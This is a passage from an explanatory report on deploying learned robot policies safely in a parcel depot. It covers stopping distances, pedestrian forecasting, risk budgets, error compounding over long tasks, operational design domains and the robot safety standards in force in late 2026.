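The first term is proportional to speed and the second to speed squared. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s². The last column shows how fast the robot would hit a stationary person it first detects 1.2 m away.

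| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Stopping distance if detection is 0.5 s late | Impact speed, person detected at 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.33 m | 0.63 m | 1.13 m | no impact |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | 1.20 m | 1.95 m | stops just in time |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.33 m | 1.93 m | 2.93 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.90 m | 3.00 m | 3.90 m | 5.40 m | 2.8 m/s |

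If the manager raises the robot's speed by a third, from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s, to meet December volumes, its stopping distance rises by 61%. A robot that would have stopped just short of someone at the old speed now hits them at 1.5 m/s.

A late detection has a similar effect. At 1.5 m/s, a half-second delay uses up 0.75 m of the 1.2 m, leaving the robot only 0.45 m in which to stop. If it never detects the person, it hits them at full speed however good the brakes are.

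A detector's misses usually aren't independent, which makes a half-second delay in detecting a person more likely than it would otherwise be. If they were independent, a detector that checks ten images a second and misses a person in one image out of ten would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 tries. But it may miss someone in a dark coat under a failing lamp in all five.

The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. If they walk towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, they cover another 1.8 m while it stops from 1.5 m/s, so it has to detect them about 3 m away. If the robot is moving at 3 m/s, it has to detect them about 7 m away. Few aisles that end in a blind corner allow that much warning. If new racking leaves only 0.6 m of clear view at a corner, the robot has to slow to just under 1 m/s there.

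The braking rate can change too. A heavy load or a wet floor might lower it from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance at 1.5 m/s from 1.2 m to about 1.6 m. An assessor should measure the braking rate with December's loads on December's floor. The same formula applies to the zone of a safety-rated scanner, which stops the wheels when something enters it, so a zone sized for June's speed may be too short in December.

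Braking offers little protection when the hazard is beside the robot. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* describes how two delivery robots from different companies smashed through glass bus shelters in Chicago within 48 hours in March 2026. One was nearly halfway past the shelter when it suddenly turned into the glass. Neither company had explained its crash. Coco, which operated the other robot, says the robot's top speed is about 5 mph (2.2 m/s) and that this was the company's first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. On the table's assumptions, a robot at that speed needs 2.3 m to stop. A robot on a pavement or in a depot aisle is often much closer than that to a wall or a person, so safety there depends on steering as well as braking.

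### Predicting people

Because a robot can't stop instantly, it has to act on where people will be a second or two from now. Most planners use a learned model to forecast several possible paths for each person, then pick the movement that does best across those forecasts. The model learns from recordings of how people moved in the past, so its forecasts are vulnerable to distribution shift.

*RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) is an early demonstration of this in simulation. A robot drove along a straight road while a pedestrian crossed at either a slow or a fast pace, and the planner adjusted the robot's speed. The team scored each run with a penalty that rises as a collision gets closer in time. The average penalty was 0.23 over 500 runs with pedestrians who walked as they had in training, and 0.44 when they walked 25% slower.

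Slower objects were generally easier for the robots that Liu and colleagues tested, but slower pedestrians were harder for the robot that Nishimura and colleagues studied. In the scene they illustrate, the robot passes safely behind a fast walker but hits a slow one, who is still in its path. An assessor can't assume that calmer surroundings are safer without checking what the robot's plan depends on.

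Part of the increase may have been unavoidable, since a slow pedestrian stays in the road for longer. The experiment had no comparison with a forecaster trained on slow walkers, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the forecaster's unfamiliarity with them and how much from the situation being harder. The cost is also not a count of collisions, so a doubled cost need not mean twice as many collisions.

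The paper's remedy is to make the forecasts deliberately pessimistic. It judges a plan by its average cost over the worst outcomes, known as conditional value at risk, rather than over all outcomes. If 95 of 100 forecast futures cost 0 and five cost 1, the average cost is 0.05, but the average over the worst 5% is 1. The forecaster learns to produce dangerous paths more often, so an ordinary planner that averages over them arrives at the cautious answer. With slow pedestrians, this reduced the cost from 0.44 to 0.34.

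A planner can also do the pessimistic calculation itself, but then it needs many forecasts to find the rare bad ones. A sample of 16 forecasts will miss a one-in-twenty outcome 44% of the time. In the experiment, a cautious planner's cost was 0.37 with 64 ordinary forecasts and 0.46 with only one. RAP's cost was 0.34 with either number, which matters for a robot that has only a fraction of a second to compute.

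This kind of pessimism protects against only some shifts. Averaging over the worst 5% of forecast outcomes is equivalent to assuming that any outcome could be up to 20 times as likely as the model predicts. If slow walkers were rare in the data and common in December, that allowance may be enough. It doesn't help with movements to which the model gives zero probability, such as a temporary worker walking backwards while pulling a pallet truck.

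### People who respond to the robot

People also change their behaviour because of the robot. In June, the depot's permanent staff might stop to let the new robot pass. By December, they may have learned that it always brakes for them and step in front of it without looking. The June recordings accurately show staff who were still wary of the robot, so they no longer represent how staff behave around it.

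Workplaces also change around the robot in more lasting ways. Sood writes that customers come to depend on a working robot within weeks and organise their work around it. In a depot, that could mean more parcels waiting along its route and more people nearby when it arrives. The robot would then be operating in busier conditions than those in which it had worked well.

A forecaster can get this interaction wrong in two ways. If it assumes people will not react, it predicts collisions that they would avoid, and the robot may hardly move in a busy aisle. Nishimura and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption makes their own method's forecasts too pessimistic. If the forecaster has learned that people usually give way, the planner may steer the robot into gaps that open only when someone moves aside. This fails when the person is carrying a box that blocks their view of the robot.

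Collecting one larger set of recordings won't fix this, because any recording shows how people behave around the robot as it drove at the time. A faster or more assertive robot will meet different behaviour, like the drone described by Sinha and colleagues. After a significant change to the robot's driving, the depot should have a person walk beside it at first, start a new log of near misses, and check the forecasts against that log.

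### Spending a risk budget along a route

A planner can also limit the total risk of a journey through risk-bounded navigation, in which the operator sets a risk budget and the planner looks for the shortest route whose estimated risk stays within it. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) extends this to several robots that share one budget.

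Earlier planners of this type deleted any stretch of route whose risk exceeded a threshold, which could make a destination unreachable. Parimi and Williams's planner keeps every stretch and adds up the risk along the route. It drops a partial route when its risk exceeds the robot's allowance, or when another route to the same point is at least as short and at least as safe. If a robot can't find a route within its allowance, the planner tries to transfer some from robots that have more than they need. In tests, the robots took wide detours around hazards when the allowance was small and cut through the middle when it was large.

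Suppose the depot measures risk as collisions per 10,000 trips and sets a budget of 10. The short route has three stretches with estimated risks of 1, 6 and 1, and the 6 is for the stretch past the packing tables. The total of 8 is within the budget, so the planner takes this route. A detour around the racking has a total risk of 4 but takes longer, so the planner would choose it only if the budget fell below 8.

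If the estimates are correct, the budget guarantees a limit on collision risk, because the chance of at least one collision on a trip can't be higher than the sum of the chances for each stretch, whether or not the stretches are independent. Parimi and Williams use a neural network to estimate the risk of each stretch from the robot's past experience rather than measuring it, so the sum is only as accurate as the network's estimates.

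Suppose that temporary staff crowd around the packing tables in December and the true risk there rises from 6 to 15. The estimate comes from June, so it stays at 6. The planner still calculates a total of 8 for the short route and takes it, although the real total is now 17. Every robot that uses the same estimates makes the same mistake, and a shared budget may send several of them past the tables at once.

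A route can exceed its risk limit even when the network's risk estimates are right on average. A planner that searches for short routes within the limit tends to pick stretches whose risk the network has underestimated, because those seem to fit within it. The chosen route is therefore riskier on average than estimated.

The depot could allow for this by planning with a smaller risk budget than it will actually accept. If the true risk might be up to twice the estimate, a planning budget of 5 rules out the short route but allows the detour, whose true risk is at most 8. If the true risk might be up to three times the estimate, the planning budget falls to 3.3, neither route qualifies, and the robot stays where it is.

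The depot needs data from December to choose the margin. Collisions are too rare to count in a few days, but hard stops are common enough. If the robot brakes hard on 5 of every 100 trips past the packing tables in the first week of December, compared with 2 in June, the depot could multiply the estimate for that stretch by 2.5. This assumes that collisions rise in proportion to hard stops. The new estimate would be 15, and the planner would switch to the detour.

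## Why do longer tasks fail more often?

A longer task gives a robot more chances to fail, and an early mistake can make every later step harder. The first effect is large even on its own. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 60% of 50-step tasks. In theory, the second effect can be far larger, though researchers disagree about when it appears. In MAGMA-Bench, an October 2026 test of robot planners, one model's success rate fell from 73% on missions of 10 to 15 skills to 22% on missions of 66 to 90 skills.

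### If steps failed independently

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, and a single failed step ruins the task. A task of H steps then succeeds with probability p^H. The table applies this to the depot's 12-skill jobs in June and 40-skill jobs in December.

| Success rate per skill | 12-skill job | 40-skill job |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 88.6% | 66.9% |
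| 97% | 69.4% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 54.0% | 12.9% |

If each skill works 97% of the time, the robot would fail most of its December jobs, even though that rate looks good in a demonstration. To finish 95% of those jobs, it would need each skill to work 99.87% of the time.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The formula overestimates the chance of success if a badly gripped carton makes the next movement harder, and underestimates it if the robot can notice a missed grasp and try again.

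The answer also depends on what counts as a step. In the depot a step is a skill, but in most of the theory it is a single command to the motors. A policy that sends ten commands a second sends thousands during a 40-skill job.

### One mistake leads to another

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the best-known argument that longer tasks fail more often than p^H implies. It shows that when a policy is trained on recordings of an expert, the gap between its performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length.

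Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a wrong action in a situation the expert would have reached. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in situations that the expert also visits, so its chance of a mistake at each step is ε.
2. The chance that it has made at least one mistake by step t is therefore at most tε.
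3. After a mistake it may be somewhere the recordings never went. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong.
4. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most tε, and the total over the task is at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The usual bound is εT², about twice as large, because it also covers policies whose mistakes cluster at the start, where they do the most damage. If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be εT.

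A toy example shows how a quadratic cost can arise. A model copies out a string of zeros and ones, predicting each digit from the one it has just written. One slip makes every later digit wrong until a second slip flips the sequence back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula for the expected number of wrong digits:

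T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/4ε + 1/2

With ε at 1%, the model gets about 9 of 50 digits wrong and about 29 of 100, so doubling the length roughly triples the errors. If each slip affected only one digit, the model would average 0.5 wrong digits in 50 and 1 in 100.

Ross and Bagnell's bound describes the worst case, but their 2010 paper also gives a smaller bound for tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. The extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a dropped parcel lands back in the cage, u is the cost of one wasted grasp, but if it rolls under the conveyor and stops the line, u is the cost of losing the rest of the job.

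In the smaller bound, ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and recordings of an expert aren't enough to measure it. Ross and colleagues address this with DAgger, which runs the policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds those answers to the training data and retrains. After several rounds, the data include the tilted cartons and crooked approaches that the policy's mistakes produce.

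### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for length can disappear without an expert on call. Suppose a policy learns from n complete demonstrations by an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability 1 − δ, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

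where R is the most reward that the whole task can yield and |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training chooses between. T does not appear. If a finished job earns 1, training chooses among 1,000 candidates, and there are 1,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 8.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The limit is the same for 12 skills and for 40.

The older argument starts from the average error per step and scales it up to the whole task. Foster and colleagues instead use the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any point in the task. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because both face the same situations until the first departure. A departure can lose at most R. They also train the model with a different score, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Training with this score fits the model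 to the distribution of whole runs, and the error shrinks as the number of runs grows.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The total reward must stay bounded as tasks get longer. If every step earns its own reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to T.
- The family of candidate policies must contain one that matches the expert.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, an extra factor of T returns.
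- The demonstrations must cover the complete long task.

A thousand 40-skill demonstrations contain over three times as many recorded actions as a thousand 12-skill ones, so training on the longer task provides more data. A depot that trains on June's 12-skill jobs and then runs 40-skill jobs does not have that extra data to protect against failures.

Human operators also break the assumption that the expert acts consistently. Foster and colleagues found that when experts act partly at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly with extra data, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game do support the main result, since the shortfall did not grow as tasks got longer.

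### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' theorem requires a policy that usually chooses exactly the expert's action. That is possible if the actions are moves on a chessboard or words in a sentence. But a motor command is a real number, so a model that outputs 0.5001 when it should output 0.5000 has not matched the expert's action.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, made this objection precise. From n exact samples of a smooth function, a model can learn to predict the function to within about 1/n and still have no chance of predicting its exact value. If only exact matches count as correct, the model's error rate is 100% however much data it has, so the bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues give no useful limit.

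They then proved that small errors can grow exponentially. They constructed tasks in which the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away on their own, and the expert is smooth and consistent. For any smooth policy that reacts only to the current state, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state, the error on some of these tasks can be at least proportional to 1.05^H times the smallest error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of commands. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 after 50 commands and 130 after 100.

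The proof relies on the learner not knowing the physics. Imagine two robot arms that respond differently to commands. Each has an expert whose corrections keep that arm steady but would send the other out of control. The recordings don't show which arm the learner has, so any policy that imitates closely will destabilise one of them. Sending no commands would keep both steady. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller errors than all of them by the end.

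The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not that parcel handling is one of them. A policy can avoid the problem if it commits to several actions at once, if its randomness depends on the situation, or if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the physical system is unstable, exponential error growth can defeat every method that learns only from recordings, unless the recordings are spread out in this way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) accepts the result and proposes committing to several actions at once and collecting more varied data as remedies.

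The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Foster and colleagues assume that the policy can match the expert exactly, while Simchowitz and colleagues study cases where it can't. Many robots involve both kinds of problem. A language model that chooses the next skill from a fixed list makes a discrete choice, so Foster and colleagues' conditions might hold for it. The policy that moves the arm outputs continuous commands, so its errors can grow in the way Simchowitz and colleagues describe.

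Most current arm policies already use one way to reduce these failures: they predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out much of it before using new observations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that policies using chunks succeeded 89.2% of the time on 90 simulated tasks, compared with 68.9% for policies that chose one action at a time. On a harder task that involved hanging up a tool, the success rates were 75.2% with chunks and 28.0% without.

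Chunks seem to help for reasons beyond shortening the task. A policy that decides once every ten actions makes a tenth of the decisions, but Lazzati and colleagues got a 94.0% success rate on the 90 tasks with a policy that decides at every step, from an observation several steps old. They think the older observation helps because it comes from before the latest errors, so it looks more like the training data. In their worst-case analysis, errors can double at every step for a one-action policy, but grow by about 27% a step with ten-step chunks or a ten-step delay. Old observations don't explain all of the benefit, because the delayed policy succeeded only 51.6% of the time on the tool task. Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to chunks combining predictions made from several different moments, much like averaging several models.

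### Missions of 10 to 90 skills

The theory concerns motor commands, but a depot job can also fail because the robot does the steps in the wrong order or skips one. In many recent systems, a language model plans the steps. It reads the instructions and the robot's reports, then picks the next skill for a policy or motion planner to carry out.

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests such planners in simulated scenes that include warehouse sorting, deliveries, laundry and coffee-making, with one to three robots. Mission length is the number of skills an expert solution needs, which ranges from 10 to 90. The 99 missions have undisturbed and disturbed versions and three wordings each, for a total of 1,254 episodes. In the disturbed versions, a grasp may fail, the camera may miss an object, a rule may change, or the user may interrupt one job with another and expect the robot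 to resume the first. The simulator handles sight and movement, so the success rates leave out most of the errors that an arm policy would add.

Bernat and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 261,646 example decisions. Before training, it succeeded in under 3% of missions of any length. The table compares its results after training with the predictions of the independent-step model. The predictions use the middle of each length range and a per-skill success rate, p, of 97.5%, which was fitted to the shortest missions.

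| Skills in mission | Observed success (95% interval) | Predicted by p^H | Per-skill rate that would match the observation | Missions with two or three robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 72.7% (65–79%) | 73% (fitted) | 97.5% | 3 of 13 |
| 16–30 | 39.3% (33–46%) | 56% | 96.0% | 5 of 18 |
| 31–45 | 32.4% (27–38%) | 38% | 97.1% | 10 of 24 |
| 46–65 | 30.0% (24–37%) | 24% | 97.9% | 5 of 16 |
| 66–90 | 21.9% (18–27%) | 14% | 98.1% | 12 of 28 |

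The model overestimates success on missions of 16 to 45 skills and underestimates it on longer ones. Chance variation in the shortest group doesn't explain this, because no single per-skill rate fits both the 16–30 group and the longest missions. If the shortest group's true success rate were 79%, the prediction for the longest missions would be about right at 23%, but the prediction for the 16–30 group would rise to 65%. If the true rate were 65%, the prediction for the 16–30 group would be 46%, nearer the observed 39%, but the prediction for the longest missions would drop to 7%.

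Longer tasks fail more often partly because the groups contain different missions. Four of the 13 shortest missions involve making coffee, compared with one of the 28 longest. Multi-robot missions make up 23% of the shortest group and 43% of the longest. In undisturbed episodes, the fine-tuned model completed 11.4% of multi-robot missions and 67.6% of single-robot ones. The share of multi-robot missions falls between the 31–45 group and the 46–65 group, which may be why success barely changes between them.

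More multi-robot missions should make the longest group look worse, but it did better than predicted. A more likely cause is that missions vary in difficulty within each group. If half of all missions have a per-skill success rate of 99.5% and half have 90%, the average mission success rate at 12.5 skills is 60%, the same as a single per-skill rate of 96% would give. At 78 skills, that single rate predicts 4% success, but the true average is 34% because the easy half still mostly succeeds. A formula fitted to short missions therefore tends to overestimate failure on long ones when it averages over easy and hard cases.

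Failures may also depend on how often instructions change, not only on the number of skills. For each model, 61% to 65% of failures ended with the model replying in text when it should have acted or making no progress until time ran out. Bernat and colleagues link these endings to declaring a mission finished too early or failing to resume suspended work. A planner is most likely to make such mistakes when instructions change, and a mission that sorts 60 similar items might contain no more changes than one that sorts 15.

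To separate the effect of length from that of the mix of missions, Bernat and colleagues compared the shortest and longest undisturbed versions of each scenario. The average share of goals completed was 1.5 to 30.1 percentage points lower in the longest versions, depending on the model, so length itself has an effect, but its size varies greatly.

Stronger models behaved differently on a common subset of 215 episodes. The success rate of Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 fell as missions got longer, while that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did not fall steadily. In undisturbed episodes, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 73.5% of single-robot missions and 74.3% of multi-robot ones. Each figure comes from about 35 episodes and could be off by 15 points, but the contrast with the small model's collapse is too large to be due to chance. When an interruption required a robot to go back to unfinished work, GPT-6.1 Sol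 succeeded in 12 of 21 cases and the fine-tuned model in none of 12.

For the depot, going from 12 skills to 40 resembles going from the shortest group to the 31–45 group, where p^H predicted 38% and the planner succeeded 32% of the time. The formula was off by 17 points for the neighbouring group, so it is a starting point at best. A better test is to run full 40-skill trial jobs and log the skill at which each one fails. Errors probably aren't compounding if the thirtieth skill fails no more often than the third, but if it fails much more often, June's success rates are a poor guide to December's.

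### How to make a long job behave like several short ones

Errors do less damage if the robot or a person can correct them before the next steps depend on them. This shortens the effective horizon, the number of steps that one mistake can spoil. Suppose each skill works 97% of the time, so a 40-skill job succeeds 30% of the time. If the robot notices 90% of its failures and retries once, and the retry works as often as the first attempt, the success rate rises to 99.6% per skill and 86% for the job. If the retry works only half the time, perhaps because the parcel is still wedged, the job succeeds 51% of the time.

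**Replanning.** A robot that chooses each action from a new observation has a chance to correct its errors, but it may not do so. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, nudged a simulated arm off course in 12 tasks and measured whether the gap from its original path grew or shrank over the next 24 commands. When the arm carried on with its planned actions, the gap clearly grew in 3% to 31% of situations, depending on the task, clearly shrank in fewer than 6%, and did neither in most. When the policy chose a new action after every command, clear growth often stopped, but the gap rarely shrank. The gap grew mostly in the first few commands, then levelled off, so errors in these tasks neither died out, as they would in the theory's stable systems, nor kept growing exponentially. Goyal suggests training policies on disturbed situations instead of expecting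 them to learn corrections from clean demonstrations.

A check between skills helps only if the planner remembers the result. In *From Failures to Supervision*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner on simulated household tasks in which cabinets closed, objects moved and grasps failed during the task. With a record of its last five actions and their outcomes, plus a map of the scene, the planner completed 67% of tasks. It completed 52% without the map and none without the record.

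Bernat and colleagues similarly found that giving a language model an accurate list of finished and remaining goals improved its success rate. Having a second copy of the same model compile the notes lowered it, because the acting model couldn't recover from gaps in them. An accurate list is easier to keep in a depot than in a household, because a barcode scan or a weight sensor on the conveyor can confirm that a parcel has arrived without relying on the planner's own record.

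Yuan and colleagues also trained a small planner to recover from failures. During data collection, a checking program with access to the simulator's true state corrected the planner after failures, and the corrected runs became training examples. The planner completed 33% of the test tasks before training, 48% after a first round that mainly taught it how to carry out the tasks, and 76% after a second round on recovering from disturbances. After a failed step, it went on to finish the task 17% of the time before training, 47% after the first round, and 69% after the second. It also repeated failing actions less often. The test had only 21 combinations of task and scene, so the second round's gain amounts to six more successes. On the few combinations where both the task and the scene were new, the trained planner succeeded only a third of the time, so skill at recovery can itself suffer from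 distribution shift.

The evidence for human checkpoints is mostly theoretical. Ross and colleagues' smaller bound applies when a competent expert could take over after a mistake and easily correct it, and a worker who inspects the job at fixed points plays a similar role. If a worker checks the depot robot after every 10 skills and fixes any failures, a 40-skill job becomes four 10-skill segments. If each skill succeeds 97% of the time, 26% of those segments contain a failure, so the worker steps in about once per job. Without the checks, 70% of jobs would fail.

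The checks don't make the robot more reliable, and they work only if the worker notices the fault. A misplaced parcel is easy to spot, but one crushed inside its carton may not be. A checkpoint also can't undo a collision, and in RoboPRO the extra collisions on multi-skill tasks came from rollouts that went on to fail. The depot should therefore put some of its checkpoints just before the skills that could hurt someone, such as the drive past the packing tables with a long carton, even if stopping at the cage would be more convenient.

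## How do operators define the conditions in which a robot may work?

Operators set out a robot's permitted conditions in an operational design domain (ODD). A useful ODD gives each condition a measurable range, a way to check it, and a response for when the robot reaches the limit. The conditions that need the most attention are those that the ODD permits but the robot has rarely met in training or tests, because no rule requires a stop. As of December 2026, standards and European law require manufacturers to state where a machine may work, but they barely cover learned policies that pick up parcels. Certified scanners that can stop the wheels before the robot hits someone don't prevent a carton from falling.

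### From roads to mines and farms

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from automated driving. SAE J3016, the standard that grades vehicles from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation), defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system. These include weather, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic. A level 4 car might drive itself only in one city and only in certain weather, whereas a level 5 car could drive in any road conditions a human driver could manage.

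*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) describes the standards that followed. ISO 34503, from 2023, covers road vehicles. OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM, sorts conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic objects such as pedestrians. It lets the writer choose between a restrictive mode, which forbids anything the list leaves out, and a permissive mode, which allows it. If a depot's list leaves out pallet trucks, the robot may work near them only under a permissive ODD. The restrictive mode is the safer default for a learned policy, because an unlisted condition is probably untested.

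In mining, the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, an industry group, specifies conditions for collision-avoidance systems, such as dust, lighting, terrain and whether the vehicle is reversing. It also provides storyboards of dangerous situations, including blind approaches and pedestrians walking into the work area. Farm machines need a broader description because they drive and work the crop at the same time, and each activity has its own limits. Felske and colleagues therefore add a layer for the work process to a model designed for roads. The depot robot also combines driving with other work, so an ODD that covers only its driving would leave out the cages, where it does most of its handling.

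### Conditions that are permitted but not covered

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates three regions. W is everything a system could meet in the real world, C is the part of W that the operational design domain (ODD) permits, and M is the part of C that the learned model covers. M also contains pockets, labelled B, where the model fails because of its design or training.

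Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but may lie outside M. A sign the model failed to learn because of the training settings lies in B. In the depot, the outdoor yard might lie outside C. The flat parcel at the back of the cage, which the robot often dropped in June, lies in B. If the ODD permits "roll cages of parcels" without further limits, an overfull December cage lies inside C but outside M.

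The gap between C and M matters most because the two usual protections, operating limits and testing, don't work there. When the robot is about to leave C, staff have an instruction to stop it and software can compare a reading with a limit. Failures in B show up in tests, so the measured success rate already includes them. In the gap, the robot passes every ODD check and works at normal speed, with no evidence that it can do the job. An hour in the yard might be more dangerous than an hour with overfull cages, but the robot should almost never be in the yard and could be handling overfull cages all December.

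The gap can be large even when a supplier has tested the full range of every factor. An ODD that lists six factors with three levels each, such as low, medium and high clutter, permits 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A supplier who starts from ordinary conditions and varies one factor at a time tests 13 of them. Many of the other 716 will be rare or harmless, but the busiest days are likely to combine high clutter, many people and long jobs.

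Nobody can define the boundary of M precisely for a large model, for the reasons Agia gives. A depot can instead use the conditions its own rollouts cover, since it can at least list those. It can then close the gap between the conditions it permits and those it has tested by testing more or permitting fewer. Permitting fewer is quicker, but only helps if the depot enforces the new limits.

### From site survey to written limits

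Operators should list every factor that could change what the robot senses, how it moves or whom it could hurt. Their survey of the site should cover every shift and season, because a single visit in June would miss temporary staff and racking changes at other times of year. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance written for road vehicles, recommends starting with a coarse list that covers everything and adding detail only where it affects the vehicle's behaviour. Very detailed descriptions can become too large to use.

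**Each factor should have a measurable range.** For example, "at least 150 lux at the front of the cage" is less open to argument than "well lit". The range should cover only the values tested. Hawkins also cites a proposal to record how often rare conditions occur. That would help the depot, because its success rate depends on both the range of conditions and the mix of boxes and bags.

**Operators need to exclude dangerous combinations.** Suppose the scanner detects people 4 m ahead. At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs about 3 m to stop for someone walking towards it. If a heavy load or a damp floor cuts the braking rate from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s², the robot needs 3.6 m. Either condition is safe alone, but together they might cut the braking rate to 0.9 m/s², and the robot would then need 4.5 m, which is beyond the scanner's range. An ODD with separate limits for load and floor would permit both at once.

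The operator should state how it will check each factor. Sensors can check some factors, but others need a person, such as a shift leader who keeps a list of everyone who has had the safety briefing. If the operator can't check a factor at all, it should check a related quantity instead or assume the worst value.

Operators should also state what the robot does when it reaches the limit of its conditions. Hawkins asks developers to show that the vehicle works safely within its conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Stopping is not always safe for the depot robot, because it might block a fire exit or leave a carton hanging above a walkway.

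A short ODD for the depot could look like this. The numbers are invented and assume that June's trials covered each range.

| Factor | Permitted | Check | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Up to two parcels touching the target, none on top | Depth camera before each grasp | Try another parcel, then ask staff to thin out the cage |
| Speed | 1.5 m/s with at least 4 m of clear view, 0.5 m/s with 1.5 to 4 m | Scanner and wheel-speed sensor | Slow down; do not enter with less than 1.5 m |
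| People | Up to 20 aisle crossings an hour, all by briefed staff | Counter at the aisle; shift leader's list | Wait in a marked bay |
| Lighting | At least 150 lux at the cage | Light sensor at each stop | Do not grasp; report the lamp |
| Floor | Dry, or damp with loads up to 10 kg | Shift leader's inspection; wheel-slip readings | Finish the trip at 0.5 m/s; staff dry the floor |
| Job length | Up to 12 skills between checks by a person | Job software counts skills | Set the load down and ask for a check |

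Conditions in December would break several of these limits at once. A 40-skill job would need at least three checks along the way, and the robot could not use the corner where the new racking leaves 0.6 m of clear view. Suppose 40% of cages meet the clutter limit and the aisle is quiet enough for 70% of the day. If the two are unrelated, the robot can do 28% of its planned work. Even if they are related, it can do at most 40%. A manager who works this out in September still has time to run trials in fuller cages, change how staff load them, or hire more people.

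### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. According to The Robot Report, these include arms mounted on movable bases, like the depot robot. According to the standards body ANSI, Part 1 (2020) requires the manufacturer to document a "specified operating environment" in which the robot's risk is acceptable. ANSI reaffirmed Part 1 in 2026 without technical changes. Part 2, which ANSI (2023) dates to July 2023, covers robots adapted for a particular application and site.

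Part 3, the newest, puts duties on the user. A3 (2026), the trade association that develops the series, published it on 23 April. It covers risk assessment and managing changes to the robot's application and its "current operating environment". A depot that follows Part 3 should therefore reassess the risk when it moves its racking in December. Part 1 is meant mainly for workplaces where people have been trained to work safely around the robots. Temporary staff on their first shift don't fit that description until someone briefs them.

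ISO 10218 is the international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as an incomplete machine and excludes places open to the public. It came out on 5 February 2025 and doesn't apply to robots made before then (ISO catalogue entry, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished application, from design and commissioning to operation and decommissioning (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). Its contents list includes use and limits, safety functions, grippers and material handling. According to The Robot Report, the United States adopted both parts as R15.06 in August 2025 and added a third part in October, because the ISO standard doesn't cover users' duties.

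ISO 3691-4 (second edition, 2023) covers driverless industrial trucks, so it is relevant to the depot robot's base. It includes requirements for preparing the area where the trucks operate, but it does not cover areas open to people who don't know the hazards.

The publishers' summaries of R15.08 and ISO 10218 list no separate requirements for learned behaviour. Under these standards, an assessor would have to treat a learned policy as another hazard in the general risk assessment, with no set number of rollouts and no required comparison between the training data and the site.

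The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, goes further. Manufacturers must determine a machine's limits, including any misuse they can reasonably foresee. Depots predictably overfill cages in the December peak, so a supplier can't address that risk just by writing "no overfull cages" in the manual. Brakes must be safe under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions that the manufacturer allows. A self-driving machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it.

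The Regulation also covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Their control systems must not make them act outside their "defined task and movement space", which amounts to an ODD for the robot's actions. An independent body must assess any machine learning system with such behaviour that ensures a safety function. The European Union's reasons include data dependency and opacity.

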